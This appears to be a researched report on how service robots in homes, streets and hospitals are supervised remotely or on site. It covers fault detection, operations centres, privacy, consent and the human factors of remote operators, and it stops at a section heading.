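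Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair, used to have groceries delivered because she was afraid to leave Brian alone for long. Now she goes out to shop or play mahjong while Robbie, the robot, stays with him. If the robot stops while she is out, Brian is the only person there, so it matters whether anyone outside the flat would notice.

The robot comes from a University of New Hampshire laboratory led by the computer scientist Momotaz Begum. Arthanat and colleagues, who work with her, tested the previous Stretch model with five couples for one to six months. It got stuck on rugs, failed to reach its charger and lost its way. Some carers said they had to "baby-sit" it. At first nobody detected failures in real time, and one participant asked for a signal so that someone could respond immediately. The team added a data logger to follow the robot's technical state remotely. After a power cut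 stopped one robot, the team also began monitoring the power supply remotely and wrote a troubleshooting guide.

The team can therefore see a fault as it happens if someone is monitoring the data. The project has not published a rota or a response time. In *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025), Begum calls the robot a research prototype that graduate students maintain and says that technical and customer support still need to be built up. Downs's student poster, *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, lists the lack of round-the-clock technical support as a limitation. Team members probably look at the data only during working hours, which would leave the couple to deal with faults on nights and weekends.

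*UNH's Dementia Care Robot Helping Participants Stay Independent at Home* (University of New Hampshire, 2026) reports that the system now runs on its own and needs no daily maintenance. This is a large advance, since Begum had earlier said on the university's project blog that robots in general were not ready for homes where nobody monitors them. But a robot that needs no daily maintenance can still fail, and the family needs to know who would notice.

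The five couples in the trials trusted the robot only with selected tasks or for short periods, even though they had volunteered out of an interest in robotics and may have been more patient with it than most households. One carer said she did not expect to leave her husband with it for three days. A shopping trip fits within these limits as long as Brian can safely manage for an hour or two without any robot.

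### NEO's booked sessions

The American company 1X uses appointments differently, both to complete chores and to collect training data for its humanoid robot, NEO. The launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), explains that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it does not yet know. NEO is 168 centimetres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and costs $20,000, or $499 a month.

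SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, an article in a Czech technology magazine, describes how an expert employed by 1X in the United States can remotely control the company's NEO robot in a private home. The owner books a time, then gives the expert access by voice command or phone. The expert wears a virtual reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. Rings of light where NEO's ears would be change colour while the expert is connected. 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets the owner mark rooms that the robot may not enter. Owners can also use a headset to control the robot themselves from anywhere.

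Early owners may need a lot of this scheduled teleoperation. When a Wall Street Journal reporter spent a day with NEO in October 2025, the robot did not complete one task by itself, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. With a person in control, it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and almost fell while closing a dishwasher. The Jerusalem Post reported that Bernt Børnich, the chief executive, acknowledged that human operators would do most of the work at first. He has also said that NEO would handle most tasks autonomously during 2026, though not very well to begin with. *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, from heise online, reported that by May 2026 the company had started production in California and planned its first deliveries to private customers by the end of the year, so evidence from months of use in customers' homes will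 take time to appear.

In a booked session, a remote expert guides the robot for an hour through a task it cannot do alone, such as folding laundry. The session does little to detect faults, because the expert disconnects when the task is done. If 1X's NEO falls over that evening, the owner has to find it and get it upright, and many older people could not lift its 30 kilograms. An owner who wants daily supervision would need 1X to check the robot's condition as well as help with chores.

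### Cameras, privacy and consent

A remote helper can do most when there is a camera in the room where the problem is, which in a home may be the bedroom or bathroom. Carers in the New Hampshire trials objected to cameras in those rooms on grounds of dignity, so the team replaced them with motion and door sensors. The team's software processed images, video and sound inside the home and then discarded them. It kept only the text of spoken commands and a record of what the robot did, which only the on-site development team could read.

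These measures protect the couple well, but they limit what a helper can learn from a distance. A log without images can show that the robot stopped beside the bathroom at 3:10, but not whether a towel or a person on the floor is blocking its way. Households that let a helper see less will need somebody to visit or phone a neighbour more often.

A 1X employee can see inside the home, but the owner controls when and where. No expert can connect without the owner's approval, and anyone in the room who knows what the colours mean can tell from the lights that an expert is connected. Børnich has said that the company cannot improve NEO without data from customers' homes, but 1X says that sharing this data is optional and that the robot works without it.

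These safeguards still leave gaps. As SMARTmania points out, blurring a face does not hide the dishes in the sink or the letters on the table, and medicine packets could reveal even more. A robot that never enters the bathroom cannot clean it or help a remote operator find someone who has fallen there. Børnich acknowledges that a security breach is always possible. An intruder who got past the company's protections could connect to the robot outside scheduled sessions.

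The owner's approval is also limited because the owner may not be the person on camera. A daughter may buy her father's robot and use her phone to approve a session in which a stranger sees his bedroom. If he has dementia, he may not remember that the family agreed to this, or understand why the lights have changed colour. Visiting carers and friends will not have agreed to the session unless someone has asked them.

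The New Hampshire researchers asked both partners in each couple to sign a consent form that described the sensors and cameras. People with dementia who had difficulty with the text gave assent, meaning they agreed without the full understanding that consent requires. A university ethics board had approved the procedure, but no such board protects the person who will live with a robot that a family orders online.

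People also change their minds. Sanborn reports that one participant first wanted a daily reminder to put on the right shoes for a walk, then came to resent it because he knew he could manage. A signature on installation day is therefore not enough for a whole year, and a scheduled call is a good time to ask again, preferably with the person who lives with the robot taking part.

A stricter arrangement than requiring the owner's approval would allow access to the camera only for a named fault or chore and end it afterwards. It would also let the person in the room refuse, even if the owner had agreed. Emergencies need a separate rule, because someone lying on the floor may be unable to approve access. The household would have to decide in advance what counts as an emergency and who may look.

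### Tasks that can wait for the next check

Daily supervision suits tasks that can be postponed or skipped. A robot that fails to vacuum on Tuesday can do it on Wednesday. A companion robot that stays silent for half a day may disappoint its owner, but a phone call can explain why. Prompts to exercise or take a walk can also be late or missed.

Medicine reminders need more care than other prompts. The New Hampshire carers regarded them as more important because a missed dose can have immediate consequences. A husband or wife in the house can also remember the doses, so daily checks are probably enough for couples. For someone who lives alone, missing a dose of some medicines could do serious harm before the next check. University of New Hampshire's *UNH Awarded $2.8 Million to Develop Robots to Care for People* describes the project's original design, in which the robot would repeat the reminder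 a few times and then alert a human caregiver elsewhere. This would help if the person ignored the robot, but a robot that has lost power can't send an alert, so the person also needs a separate backup, such as a pill dispenser with its own alarm.

Daily checks and scheduled sessions are poorly suited to alarms that must work at a particular moment. In one of the New Hampshire homes, the robot stood near the bedroom of a person with severe dementia who was likely to fall on getting up. When its computer vision detected an attempt to leave the bed, the robot told the person not to stand and alerted the caregiver. Twice this kept the person in bed. The alarm worked because the caregiver was close enough to come, so it was a form of on-site supervision. At 87 per cent availability, such an alarm would be out of order for about one hour in eight, and the caregiver might go to sleep believing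 that it was working.

The same applies to a robot that lifts people or carries urgent medicines. A household or care home deciding how often to check a robot should consider the longest time a fault could go unnoticed, rather than the average. Even if weekday checks find most faults within a day, a fault that occurs after Friday morning's check can go unnoticed until Monday.

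## Round-the-clock remote supervision: how an operations centre works

An operations centre has someone on duty whenever the robots are working, so a robot that stops on Friday afternoon can get help within minutes instead of waiting until Monday. One centre can serve robots in many buildings or cities.

Much of what outsiders know about the daily work of these centres comes from *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), a study of street delivery robots. It draws on interviews with 15 people in the industry, from five countries, about what happens when a robot needs help.

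### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robot is carrying groceries along a pavement at nine in the evening and a van has parked across its path. The robot searches for another route, finds none and stops.

Developers write the rules that determine whether a stopped robot calls for help. Typical triggers are wheels that turn without moving the robot, a position that no longer matches the map, and a low confidence score. Robotics 24/7 describes how Plus One Robotics, an American company whose software guides parcel-sorting arms, uses these scores. When the software's confidence in its next pick falls below a threshold, a remote worker looks at the picture and chooses the parcel, usually in about six seconds. Setting the threshold too high causes needless calls, while setting it too low lets errors through. Stopping can also cause harm. One interviewee in *Navigating the Last Mile*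 described a robot that got stuck on a crossing and held up all the traffic.

The robot now sends its camera images, its location and a record of what it has already tried. Without that record, the operator may waste a minute retrying a detour that has just failed. Interviewees said that operators who switch between robots start each call without knowing what led up to it. The connection may also fail, which seven of the 15 interviewees named as a main obstacle. They blamed crowded mobile networks and narrow streets between tall buildings. One expected that if several robots got stuck at the same flooded junction, their operators would all open the cameras at once and the video would stutter too badly for remote control. A short text alert can often get through when video can't, so the robot should send that first.

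At the centre, the request joins a queue. In some companies an administrator assigns each call to an operator, and in others software does. The queue should put dangerous stops ahead of delays, so that a robot standing in a road gets help before one outside a locked gate. But if the robot has mistaken its position, the software may rank a dangerous stop as harmless. Calls also arrive in bunches, because a snowfall or a network fault can stop many robots at once, and each one then takes longer to help.

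The operator usually follows a script, which may start with reading the logs and go on to resetting a camera, restarting the robot's computer or checking the battery. These steps don't help with the van blocking the robot's way, so the operator checks the cameras, sees that there is room to pass on the left and marks a path on the map, which the robot follows by itself. In easier cases, a "go" is enough. If such advice fails, the operator steers the robot directly, often with a keyboard or an ordinary game controller. Most interviewees preferred advising the robot to steering it. With either method, the operator can misjudge a gap or miss a child standing beside the robot, and video delay makes both mistakes more likely.

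Once the robot has passed the van, the operator hands control back. The screen should then show clearly who is in control. Otherwise the operator may turn to the next call while the robot is still waiting for a command. Sometimes an operator has to check the robot before it moves. According to The Robot Report, if a robot had tipped over, operators at the Singapore support company Cognicept kept its motors locked until they had looked at all the sensor data and alerted someone.

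The operator or the software then logs where the robot stopped, why, and what solved the problem. A good log can prevent the next call. *Navigating the Last Mile* suggests storing the detour that one operator has marked, so that the next robot to reach the van can use it. But logs can also spread mistakes, especially if engineers train new software on them, so Plus One sorts its records before training. If a box bursts, for instance, a robot could learn to put every loose item on the conveyor, which would disrupt the sorting machines further along.

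If the robot has tipped over, run out of power or lost its connection completely, the operator sends a field worker. Delivery companies keep a small number on standby. One interviewee said that many operators call out field workers too early because they get frustrated with the script or think it takes too long. Each needless trip leaves another robot waiting. The researchers propose making the dispatch command harder to reach until the operator has tried everything else. This would save trips, but a robot lying in a road needs an exception, since a few minutes' delay for troubleshooting could cause an accident.

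### Silent failures

The robot raised the alarm about the van, as exception-based supervision requires. Under continuous watching, a person might have noticed the problem first. *Navigating the Last Mile* found centres organised around each method. In one, an observer watched the robots but could not act, an operator above the observer dealt with problems, and a shift manager oversaw both. In another, one person could look after seven robots, dealing with their alerts in turn. The layered centre lets each person concentrate on one job, but a problem has to go through more people before anyone acts. The single operator acts sooner but may struggle when several robots send alerts at once.

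Continuous watching uses a lot of labour. If each robot needs two minutes of help an hour, someone who watches three robots spends six minutes helping and the other 54 looking at machines that are working properly. Exception-based supervision frees most of those 54 minutes for other robots, but the centre can miss failures that the robots don't report.

A silent failure is one that the robot does not report, either because its software has not detected the problem or because it can no longer send a message. A delivery robot may mistake one corridor for a similar one and drive to the wrong ward. Its navigation program may freeze, or its battery may die before it can send an alert. In each case the operator sees no alert, just as when the robot is working normally. Centres can use three kinds of check to detect silent failures.

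The simplest status signal is a heartbeat, a short message that the robot sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running and connected. If the interval is ten seconds and the centre's computer raises an alarm after three missed messages, staff learn within about half a minute that a robot has lost power. But the small program that sends the heartbeat may keep running after the navigation program has frozen. If each message also includes the distance covered since the last one, the computer can compare the robot's progress with its planned route, which helps to detect such a freeze.

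An independent alarm comes from a sensor or a person outside the system that has failed. Plus One points a second camera at the place where the arm puts parcels down, which checks their position and can show that the arm has picked up two parcels instead of one. In a hospital, the alarm may be a phone call from staff. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Robots Tilly and Mo set supply chain in motion*, an old article about two TUG delivery robots, gave staff a number to ring if they noticed a lost or disabled robot. A nurse can call even if the robot has no power, but she has to know the number, and at 3 a.m. there may be nobody in the corridor to notice the robot.

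Operators can also check robots that have not raised an alert. If one operator views each of 20 robots for ten seconds in every 20-minute period, this takes 200 seconds, or a sixth of the operator's time. If the software shuffles the order each time, a visible fault goes unseen for about 12 minutes on average and never more than 40. A fixed order would cut the average to ten minutes, but the operator could keep missing a fault that comes and goes at regular intervals. Random viewing also tests the alerts. If operators find five stuck robots in a month that had raised no alert, the detection software has a gap. A brief look will still miss some errors, such as a robot driving normally down the wrong corridor.

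### Baemin's delivery robots

The South Korean delivery platform Baemin has moved from watching its robots continuously to handling exceptions, and has published figures from before and after the change. Woowa Brothers, which runs Baemin, began with two people per robot. Kim reported in *Now Baemin Robots Deliver Even in Parks* (2022) that each robot in a lakeside park in Suwon had one remote operator and one on-site operator.

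The company opened a grocery service in Seoul's Gangnam District in February 2025. *No dilly-dallying here* (Cho, 2025) described four robots working on weekday afternoons and evenings. One remote operator covered two or three of them, and according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (세계일보), nobody walked beside them. The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* reports that by December 2026 the fleet had grown to more than 20 robots, and one operator could cover them all.

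| | Suwon, 2022 | Gangnam, February 2025 | Gangnam, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operators | One per robot | One per two or three robots | One for more than 20 robots |
| On-site operators beside the robot | One per robot | None | None |
| Working hours | Weekdays, 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Weekdays, 2 to 9 p.m. | 14 hours a day |
| Delivery range | About 600 metres | 1.5 kilometres | About 2.5 kilometres |

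Woowa Brothers credits the change to its monitoring system. At first, operators had to watch every robot. According to Segye Ilbo, the system now alerts them only to situations that need remote action. Over the same period, remote interventions per delivery fell to about an eighth of their initial level.

The published figures support the company's explanation, because fewer interventions per delivery could not alone have produced the saving. Monthly autonomous distance rose from 56 kilometres at launch to more than 7,000, while the average distance per order rose by only 17 per cent, so the number of deliveries must have grown about a hundredfold. Each delivery needs an eighth as many interventions as before, so total interventions should be roughly 13 times the launch figure. The 56 kilometres may cover only the four days that the service ran in February 2025, but even then total interventions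 would have more than doubled. Operators seem to be answering more requests than before, and they have time because they no longer watch robots that need no help.

Despite the headline, the 99.2 per cent figure is the share of distance driven without human intervention. The share of journeys completed without it could be very different. On a two-kilometre trip, 0.8 per cent is 16 metres. If an operator steered every robot for 16 metres of such a trip, every journey would involve human help, yet the figure would still be 99.2 per cent. The figure also leaves out time spent standing still, so a robot that waits five minutes for an operator to press "go" adds nothing to the 0.8 per cent.

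The ratio of one operator to more than 20 robots is also less demanding than it sounds. If the robots run every day, 7,000 kilometres a month is about 17 kilometres per working hour across the fleet. At their launch speed of up to 1.5 metres a second, about three robots would be on the road at any moment, or six if waits at crossings halve their average speed. The rest are probably charging, loading or waiting for orders. The area has just over 20 robots, so the company has not shown there that one person could cover 40. The service also stops for ten hours a day, so it does not yet test overnight supervision.

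A count of remote interventions leaves out work done on the street. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* found that in two other robot test districts in Seoul, run by unnamed companies, field staff steered the robots to their waiting places each morning. The staff hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders, and came out if someone had trouble. Baemin's robots in Gangnam have no such escort, but someone still has to change their batteries.

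The company told Kim Hyeon-i (김현이, 2026) of the newspaper Seoul Shinmun that its robot had not caused an accident, although passing vehicles had hit it. So far the robots deliver only to the ground floor. Woowa Brothers plans to send them up to apartment doors in 2027, when they may also need help with entrance doors and lifts.

### What delivery-robot operators deal with

*Navigating the Last Mile* groups the situations that need a remote operator into seven kinds. The examples below come from the interviews, and the responses are typical but can vary.

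| Situation | Example | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| People | Someone puts a bucket over the robot | Speak through the loudspeaker or ask passers-by to help |
| Connection | The mobile network is overloaded | Wait for it to recover or send a field worker |
| Blocked route | Bins or scooters fill the pavement | Mark another path |
| Ground and weather | Snow hides the edge of the pavement | Advise the robot or steer it |
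| Complex traffic | The robot reaches a difficult junction | Approve the crossing |
| Rules | The law forbids robots to cross a road alone | Take control for the crossing |
| Malfunction | The lid jams or the battery runs low | Try to open the lid remotely or send a field worker |

Better software should reduce some of these calls much faster than others. A robot can learn to get around scooters, but where the law requires a person at every crossing, it will still need an operator however well it drives. The researchers suggest marking these crossings on the map so that the centre knows before the robot arrives that it will need someone.

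People are harder to plan for. Interviewees described children surrounding a robot to see what it would do, and passers-by setting a fallen one back on its wheels. When a driver and a robot both pause at a crossing, they can't use eye contact to settle who goes first, and both may start at once. An operator may have to calm an angry pedestrian, persuade a group to step aside or help a customer whose code does not work. The researchers therefore recommend that companies hire and train operators for communication as well as technical skill.

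Remote driving is tiring, and how tiring depends largely on the interface. One interviewee said that someone with a well-designed interface could drive for 12 hours, but that awkward buttons and slow video would exhaust the same person after four. Another said that remote drivers have to concentrate harder because they lack the sounds and movements they would notice inside a vehicle. Interviewees wanted a map that is always visible, cameras facing in several directions and a camera inside the cargo box.

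The researchers interviewed 15 people, of whom only a few work inside operations centres and some came from very young companies. They also did not measure how often each situation occurs. The list is therefore a good guide to what a new centre should prepare for, but not to how many people it needs. A company could work out its staffing by recording the number and length of its own calls for a few weeks.

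### Cognicept's shared support centre

A robot company with a small fleet may not have enough calls to keep one operator busy. In about 2019, Cognicept addressed this by supporting several companies' robots from one centre. Communications of the ACM's *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop* reports that its first customer was Savioke, a Californian maker of hotel delivery robots, with 60 machines. Michael Sayre, Cognicept's chief executive, estimated that it would take 300 to 500 robots to occupy one person fully. By that estimate, Savioke's robots provided at most a fifth of one operator's work, but someone still had to be available whenever they needed help.

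The most common problems were robots that had lost their position and robots that had locked their own motors after an unexpected bump or movement. When a robot was lost, the operator compared its sensor readings with the map and reset its position. Junior staff handled most calls and passed harder ones to a line manager, who had more technical knowledge and was responsible for five operators. If nobody could solve the problem remotely, Cognicept contacted a named person at the site, such as the hotel's front desk or a warehouse foreman, depending on the shift.

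That contact proved useful when a drunken wedding guest took a robot up to his room. The operators could not make sense of its error codes until they opened the video and saw him showing the robot to his friends. They could not intervene remotely, so they told the hotel staff where to collect it.

Sayre expected the service to cut failure rates from around 25 per cent in some cases to 1 per cent, but this was a young company's forecast, not a measured result. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, pointed out that a company that outsources its support loses direct knowledge of when its robots fail. Cognicept could reduce this problem by passing its records of failures and repairs to manufacturers, but they would still depend on an outside firm for the information. Starship, an Estonian maker of street delivery robots, kept the work in-house because it regarded its operators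 as highly skilled.

Bilge Mutlu, a robotics researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was also concerned that operators who keep switching between different makes of robot could burn out, and that an outside company would gain a view into private places, including hospitals. A care home that buys a robot should therefore ask who will look through its cameras, since it may not be the company whose name is on the machine.

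### Remote support for hospital robots

Hospital robot makers usually get too few calls from each site to keep an operator busy, so they pool calls from their customers. When a TUG robot at Vanderbilt ran into trouble, a technician at Aethon's Pittsburgh centre looked through its camera and could control it remotely. If the robot was just in the way, hospital staff could press a red button to pause it, move it aside and press a green button to send it on.

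Diligent Robotics has a similar arrangement in Austin, Texas, for its Moxi robots. Serve Robotics (2026), which was buying the company, reported nearly 100 Moxi robots in over 25 hospitals, or about four in each. Few hospitals could justify a round-the-clock support team for four robots, but a central team can serve all the hospitals.

According to Diligent Robotics' job advertisement *Technical Support Specialist* (2026), the Austin staff monitor the fleet, troubleshoot live and contact the hospital when necessary. If they cannot solve a problem at the first attempt, they write a detailed ticket and pass it to another department. The team works nights, weekends and holidays because hospitals never close. New staff must also take a course on HIPAA, the American law that protects patients' health information. This training partly addresses Mutlu's concern about outsiders' access to hospitals.

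The company has also employed people inside hospitals. Diligent Robotics' *Clinical Robot Associate* advertises a part-time post at Northwestern in Chicago for someone to assist the robots and deal with unexpected situations. The post is three eight-hour shifts a week, so it covers only 24 of the week's 168 hours.

Diligent is also trying to reduce the number of calls. Diligent Robotics (2026) announced in August that a new version, Moxi 2.0, can resolve more situations by itself and work for up to 18 hours a day. The company did not say how much this reduces requests for help. Longer hours also give each robot more chances to get stuck, so the Austin team's workload will shrink only if requests per hour fall enough to offset the longer hours.

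## What changes when the supervisor is not in the room

When a Moxi robot stops outside a hospital lift, both a technician in Austin and a nurse on the ward may be able to help it. The technician has diagnostic tools and only robots to look after, but sees less of the scene. The nurse also has patients to care for, but can see the whole corridor and move whatever is in the way. A hospital that relies on the technician still has to find someone else for the physical work.

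Few experiments have compared the same supervisor working on-site and remotely with the same robot. Most of the evidence comes from remote driving, simulators and laboratory tasks, so it is more useful for predicting the direction of a difference in a care home than its size.

### What a remote operator perceives

*Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (2026) defines situation awareness in remote work as perceiving what matters for the task, understanding what it means and anticipating what may happen after the next command. An operator helping the linen robot has to spot the hoist, realise that it blocks the corridor and predict whether the robot's rear corner will clear the wall when it turns. A care worker in the corridor needs to know the same things but can step sideways for a better look.

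A remote operator also cannot feel touch or movement and loses much of the sound. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* gives the example of ship crews, who often switch off the autopilot in rough seas and steer by hand to feel how the vessel moves. Some remote drivers have described driving "deaf" or feeling as if they were in a game. An operator who feels detached may underestimate the danger to people at the scene.

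Extra cameras do not always help. In experiments for her doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) found that people understood a driving scene less well when she added a rear view to the front one. The type of display matters too, as people who watched 360-degree video in a headset made faster and more accurate decisions than people who watched it on a screen. A robot maker should therefore test each new camera view with operators before adding it.

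In an earlier experiment, reported in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) showed ten people eight driving videos. When each video stopped, the participants described what was happening and what might happen next. Mutzenich's later test of awareness covers the surroundings, possible hazards, the vehicle's movements and other road users.

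A care robot's operator also needs to know about the resident. If the camera shows a man sitting on the floor beside his bed, he may have fallen, or he may sit there every morning to put on his shoes. His usual carer would know at once. An operator who has never met him has to ask, and his answer may be unreliable if he has dementia.

Field data from remote driving suggest that practice partly makes up for not being on site. In *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied 25 trainees who drove cars through Las Vegas from a control centre. A safety driver sat in each car and took over when necessary. Over about 14,300 kilometres, the safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of something the trainee had done or failed to do, an average of once every 78 kilometres. Trainees had the most trouble in their first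 200 kilometres, when typical errors included braking late for traffic signs.

Hans works for Vay, the company that ran the cars. The trainees drove only in daylight and dry weather. The study did not compare their remote driving with their driving from inside the car, so it cannot show how many of the 183 errors were due to driving remotely. It still suggests that new operators need supervised practice even if they already drive well.

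### Sharing the picture

A rescue often involves two people, such as an operator and a care worker, and each needs to know what the other can see. In October 2026, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues tested 16 people in pairs (*Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*). One person flew a simulated drone and the other drove a ground robot with an arm. Together they had to find and shut off a radiation source in a nuclear power station and bring a dummy to safety.

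The pairs worked in three arrangements. With shared screens, both people saw the pictures from both robots and from fixed cameras. With separate screens, each saw only their own robot's picture.

| Arrangement | Time to finish | Collisions per trial | Awareness questions answered correctly | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same room, shared screens | 293 seconds | 0.9 | 91% | 38 |
| Apart, shared screens | 352 seconds | 3.0 | 80% | 58 |
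| Same room, separate screens | 385 seconds | 3.3 | 69% | 42 |

Pairs did best when they sat together and shared their screens. They also needed fewer words, about 158 per trial, compared with 250 when they were apart and 299 when their screens were separate. Sitting apart raised workload most, while separate screens reduced awareness more.

Everyone in the experiment was away from the robots, so it compares ways of organising a remote team and provides no direct evidence about on-site supervision. The sample was small and the participants were not professional operators. Kenan and colleagues also did not test people who were apart and had separate screens, as is usual when an operator phones a care worker. Judging by the other results, that combination is likely to be the hardest. Sending the robot's camera picture to the care worker's phone would improve it at little expense.

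### Long watches and rare events

People who watch for rare events become less likely to detect them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces laboratory research on the effect to Norman Mackworth in 1948. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. Their performance was reliably worse after the first half hour.

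Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A centre that relies on continuous watching should therefore rotate its staff and give them feedback.

Researchers still dispute what causes the decline. Suppose an operator has to judge whether a stationary robot is stuck or only waiting for a lift. The operator may become worse at telling the two apart, which is a loss of sensitivity. They may also want to be more certain before they raise an alarm, which is a stricter criterion. Researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′, from the share of stuck robots that the operator reports (the hit rate) and the share of waiting robots that the operator reports by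 mistake (the false-alarm rate):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. An operator with 84 per cent hits and 2.3 per cent false alarms has a d′ of 1 − (−2), or 3. If the operator only becomes more cautious, hits might fall to 69 per cent and false alarms to 0.6 per cent, which leaves d′ at 3. But a short test may produce too few false alarms to show that they have dropped. If researchers still record 2.3 per cent, d′ seems to have fallen to 2.5, and they may mistake the operator's caution for a loss of sensitivity. *Beyond detection rate* identifies this as a major weakness of vigilance research, because most participants raise very few false alarms.

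Studies disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they watch. Most studies in the 1960s and 1970s suggested that people become more reluctant to report a signal. A 1995 review by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions and found in the vast majority that people also lose sensitivity, meaning they get worse at telling signals from other events. Thomson and colleagues later challenged this finding by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals and adding some names of other animals to provoke more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of word, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared. A recent reanalysis of a large experiment suggests a third cause, which is that people stop responding altogether for periods, perhaps because they are looking away or daydreaming.

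Klein and Feltmate conclude that some of the measured loss is an artefact, but that it would be wrong to dismiss the loss entirely. The remedy depends on the cause: a clearer display helps an operator who cannot tell a stuck robot from a waiting one, but does little for an operator who has stopped looking.

The laboratory results also fit some robot problems better than others. Most experiments use signals that appear only briefly. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. A robot stuck in a corridor remains visible, so a tired operator has many chances to notice it. When a resident stumbles against the robot and recovers, the event may last only two seconds, and an operator is likely to miss it late in a watch.

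Where operators look matters, as well as how long they have been watching. In August 2026, Zhou and colleagues reported on 12 novices who each watched eight minutes of video from two robots, shown in six camera views. Relative to how much of the session each activity took up, participants switched their gaze to a robot more often when it was doing precise work with its gripper and less often when it was driving or standing idle. One participant described feeling bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to discover something new.

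This is a problem for anyone supervising delivery robots, because a stuck robot looks idle. The participants talked aloud to the robots, which may have affected where they looked, and the study did not test whether they detected faults. Still, the study gives a reason to mark a stopped robot on the screen with a timer or a colour, so that the operator notices it even if it doesn't look interesting.

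### Switching between robots

An operator who switches from one robot to another has to work out where the second robot is, what it was doing and why it stopped. This takes time and causes errors. A remote operator may switch dozens of times a shift because the next robot can be in another city. A care worker usually has only one or two robots and already knows the building, but she also has to switch between the robot and her residents.

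In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people with no experience of remote control guided between one and four simulated cars through roadworks. All the requests arrived at once, and participants had two minutes to deal with them. As the number of requests rose, participants missed more of them and took longer to get to each one. Their average workload score rose from 5.5 out of 20 with one car to 9.5 with four.

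The control method made a large difference. Participants missed the most requests when they had to draw the car's path with a mouse. They preferred choosing from paths that the software suggested, and cars also waited the least with this method. A centre can therefore reduce the harm from simultaneous requests by giving operators options they can approve quickly.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of switching between cars, because four cars sharing two minutes would have only 30 seconds each even if switching were instant. It also leaves out network delay, which would make real requests harder to handle.

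Switching between machines on a schedule avoids some surprises but creates gaps in monitoring. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a plan for one person to supervise six ships on the open sea, spending about ten minutes an hour on each and leaving it unwatched for the other 50. The review warns that even one uncrewed ship is hard to monitor properly with current screens. Ten minutes an hour may be enough for a ship far from traffic, but problems can develop much faster with a robot among frail residents.

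### Four parts of delay

After a robot sends an alert, the time until it is safe or moving again has four parts:

total delay = network delay + wait for an operator + time to understand + time to act

In an illustrative case, a remote intervention takes 201 seconds if the network adds one second, the operator is busy for two minutes, understanding the scene takes 20 seconds and guiding the robot takes a minute. Halving the network delay would save half a second, while adding an operator to halve the wait would save a minute. On-site supervision has no network delay, but the care worker has to finish what she is doing and walk to the robot. Once there, she will probably understand the scene sooner than a remote operator would.

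Network delay matters more in teleoperation, because it affects every movement. If the picture and the command together take a second to arrive, a robot moving at half a metre a second travels 50 centimetres before it responds to what the operator saw. That is far enough to hit someone who has stepped out of a doorway, so the robot must move slowly or stop by itself when something gets close.

Capy, Kwok and colleagues (2025), in *From Canada to Japan*, tested controlling a robot from about 10,000 kilometres away, with care work in mind. At a Canadian university, 24 people used hand controllers to move a bottle 40 centimetres, once with a robot arm in the same room and once with a robot in Japan. They watched both robots on a screen. The delay on the connection to Japan averaged about a second and was sometimes longer. The workload participants reported did not differ significantly between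 the two robots, and the scores for ease of use were similar.

Capy and colleagues conclude that distance made no significant difference to how people perceived the robots, but their results include one exception, since participants rated the local robot as slightly more competent. Participants were also more likely to complete the task with the local robot (96 per cent) than with the one in Japan (75 per cent). Distance may not explain this gap, because the robots, the bottles and the way of gripping them also differed. The study shows that novices can do a simple task across an ocean without finding it much harder, but not that they can do it equally well or could safely help a person to drink.

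The wait for an operator depends on staffing and on how many robots call at once, so a time measured at one centre is little help in predicting the wait at another. The operator must then understand the scene, and most measurements of how long this takes come from people inside self-driving cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* cites studies reporting response times of 3 to 20 seconds.

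These drivers were already in the car and could feel its speed, while a remote operator may start without knowing where the vehicle is. A driver can also touch the wheel before fully understanding the scene, so the time to first input may understate how long understanding takes. A care-robot company should measure how long its own operators take to correctly describe what is happening.

Advance information can shorten the time an operator needs to understand the situation before taking over. Reisinger (2025), in *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, varied how long 47 people could watch a simulated traffic scene before taking over. Extra time was especially helpful in complex scenes, and adding sensor information to the video also helped. The linen robot could call the operator as it approaches a crowded corridor, before it gets stuck.

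*Attention and Communication* (Nickerson and Skiena, 2005) cites a study in which the average intervention in remote driving lasted 161 seconds. Cameras, networks and robots have improved greatly since then, so the figure is out of date. But long interventions are still a concern, because an operator who spends nearly three minutes steering one robot can hardly watch the others.

### What only someone nearby can do

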